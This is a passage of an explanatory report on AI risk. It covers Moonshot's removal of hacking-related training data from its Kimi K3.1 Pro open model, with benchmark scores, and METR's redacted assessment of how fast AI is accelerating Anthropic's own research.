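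| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the increase in hacking skill therefore came with training that Moonshot considered acceptable, or built on what K3 already knew. A developer that avoids dangerous tasks can still produce a dangerous capability by training on useful ones, as Anthropic found when Mythos Preview learned to write exploits.

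Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot says it succeeded because K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removals also kept it below DeepSeek's open model, which the unmodified version would have beaten. Moonshot adds that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

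Still, a model that solves 81% of these tasks is a capable attacker, and as Constantin notes, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Users can also train it further, perhaps on the kind of material Moonshot removed. K3.1 Pro remained good at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

This case supports measuring dangerous skills. Moonshot noticed the growing skill and found out how little the removals had achieved because it had a test of hacking. Other developers couldn't train on the test because it was internal, but that also kept outsiders from using it to check the result.

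### Anthropic redacts the evidence on AI research

Anthropic faced a similar conflict over how much to publish. For about 11 weeks in 2026, it let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw internal test scores, data on training and computing, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

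METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. So models already give their developer real help with AI research, one of the dangerous tasks on Open Philanthropy's list. METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

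Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse. McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive.

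Both reasons are plausible, and an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered, because a company would want to withhold anything that would speed up its rivals. METR had some protection against misleading redactions. It could say that Anthropic had removed something and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

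Unlike a typical public benchmark, the arrangement let governments and the public learn roughly how fast the capability was growing without giving rivals a set of tasks to train on or the methods behind the progress. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The warning was still specific enough to bear on Anthropic's own commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.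 In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could examine the full evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to its rivals.
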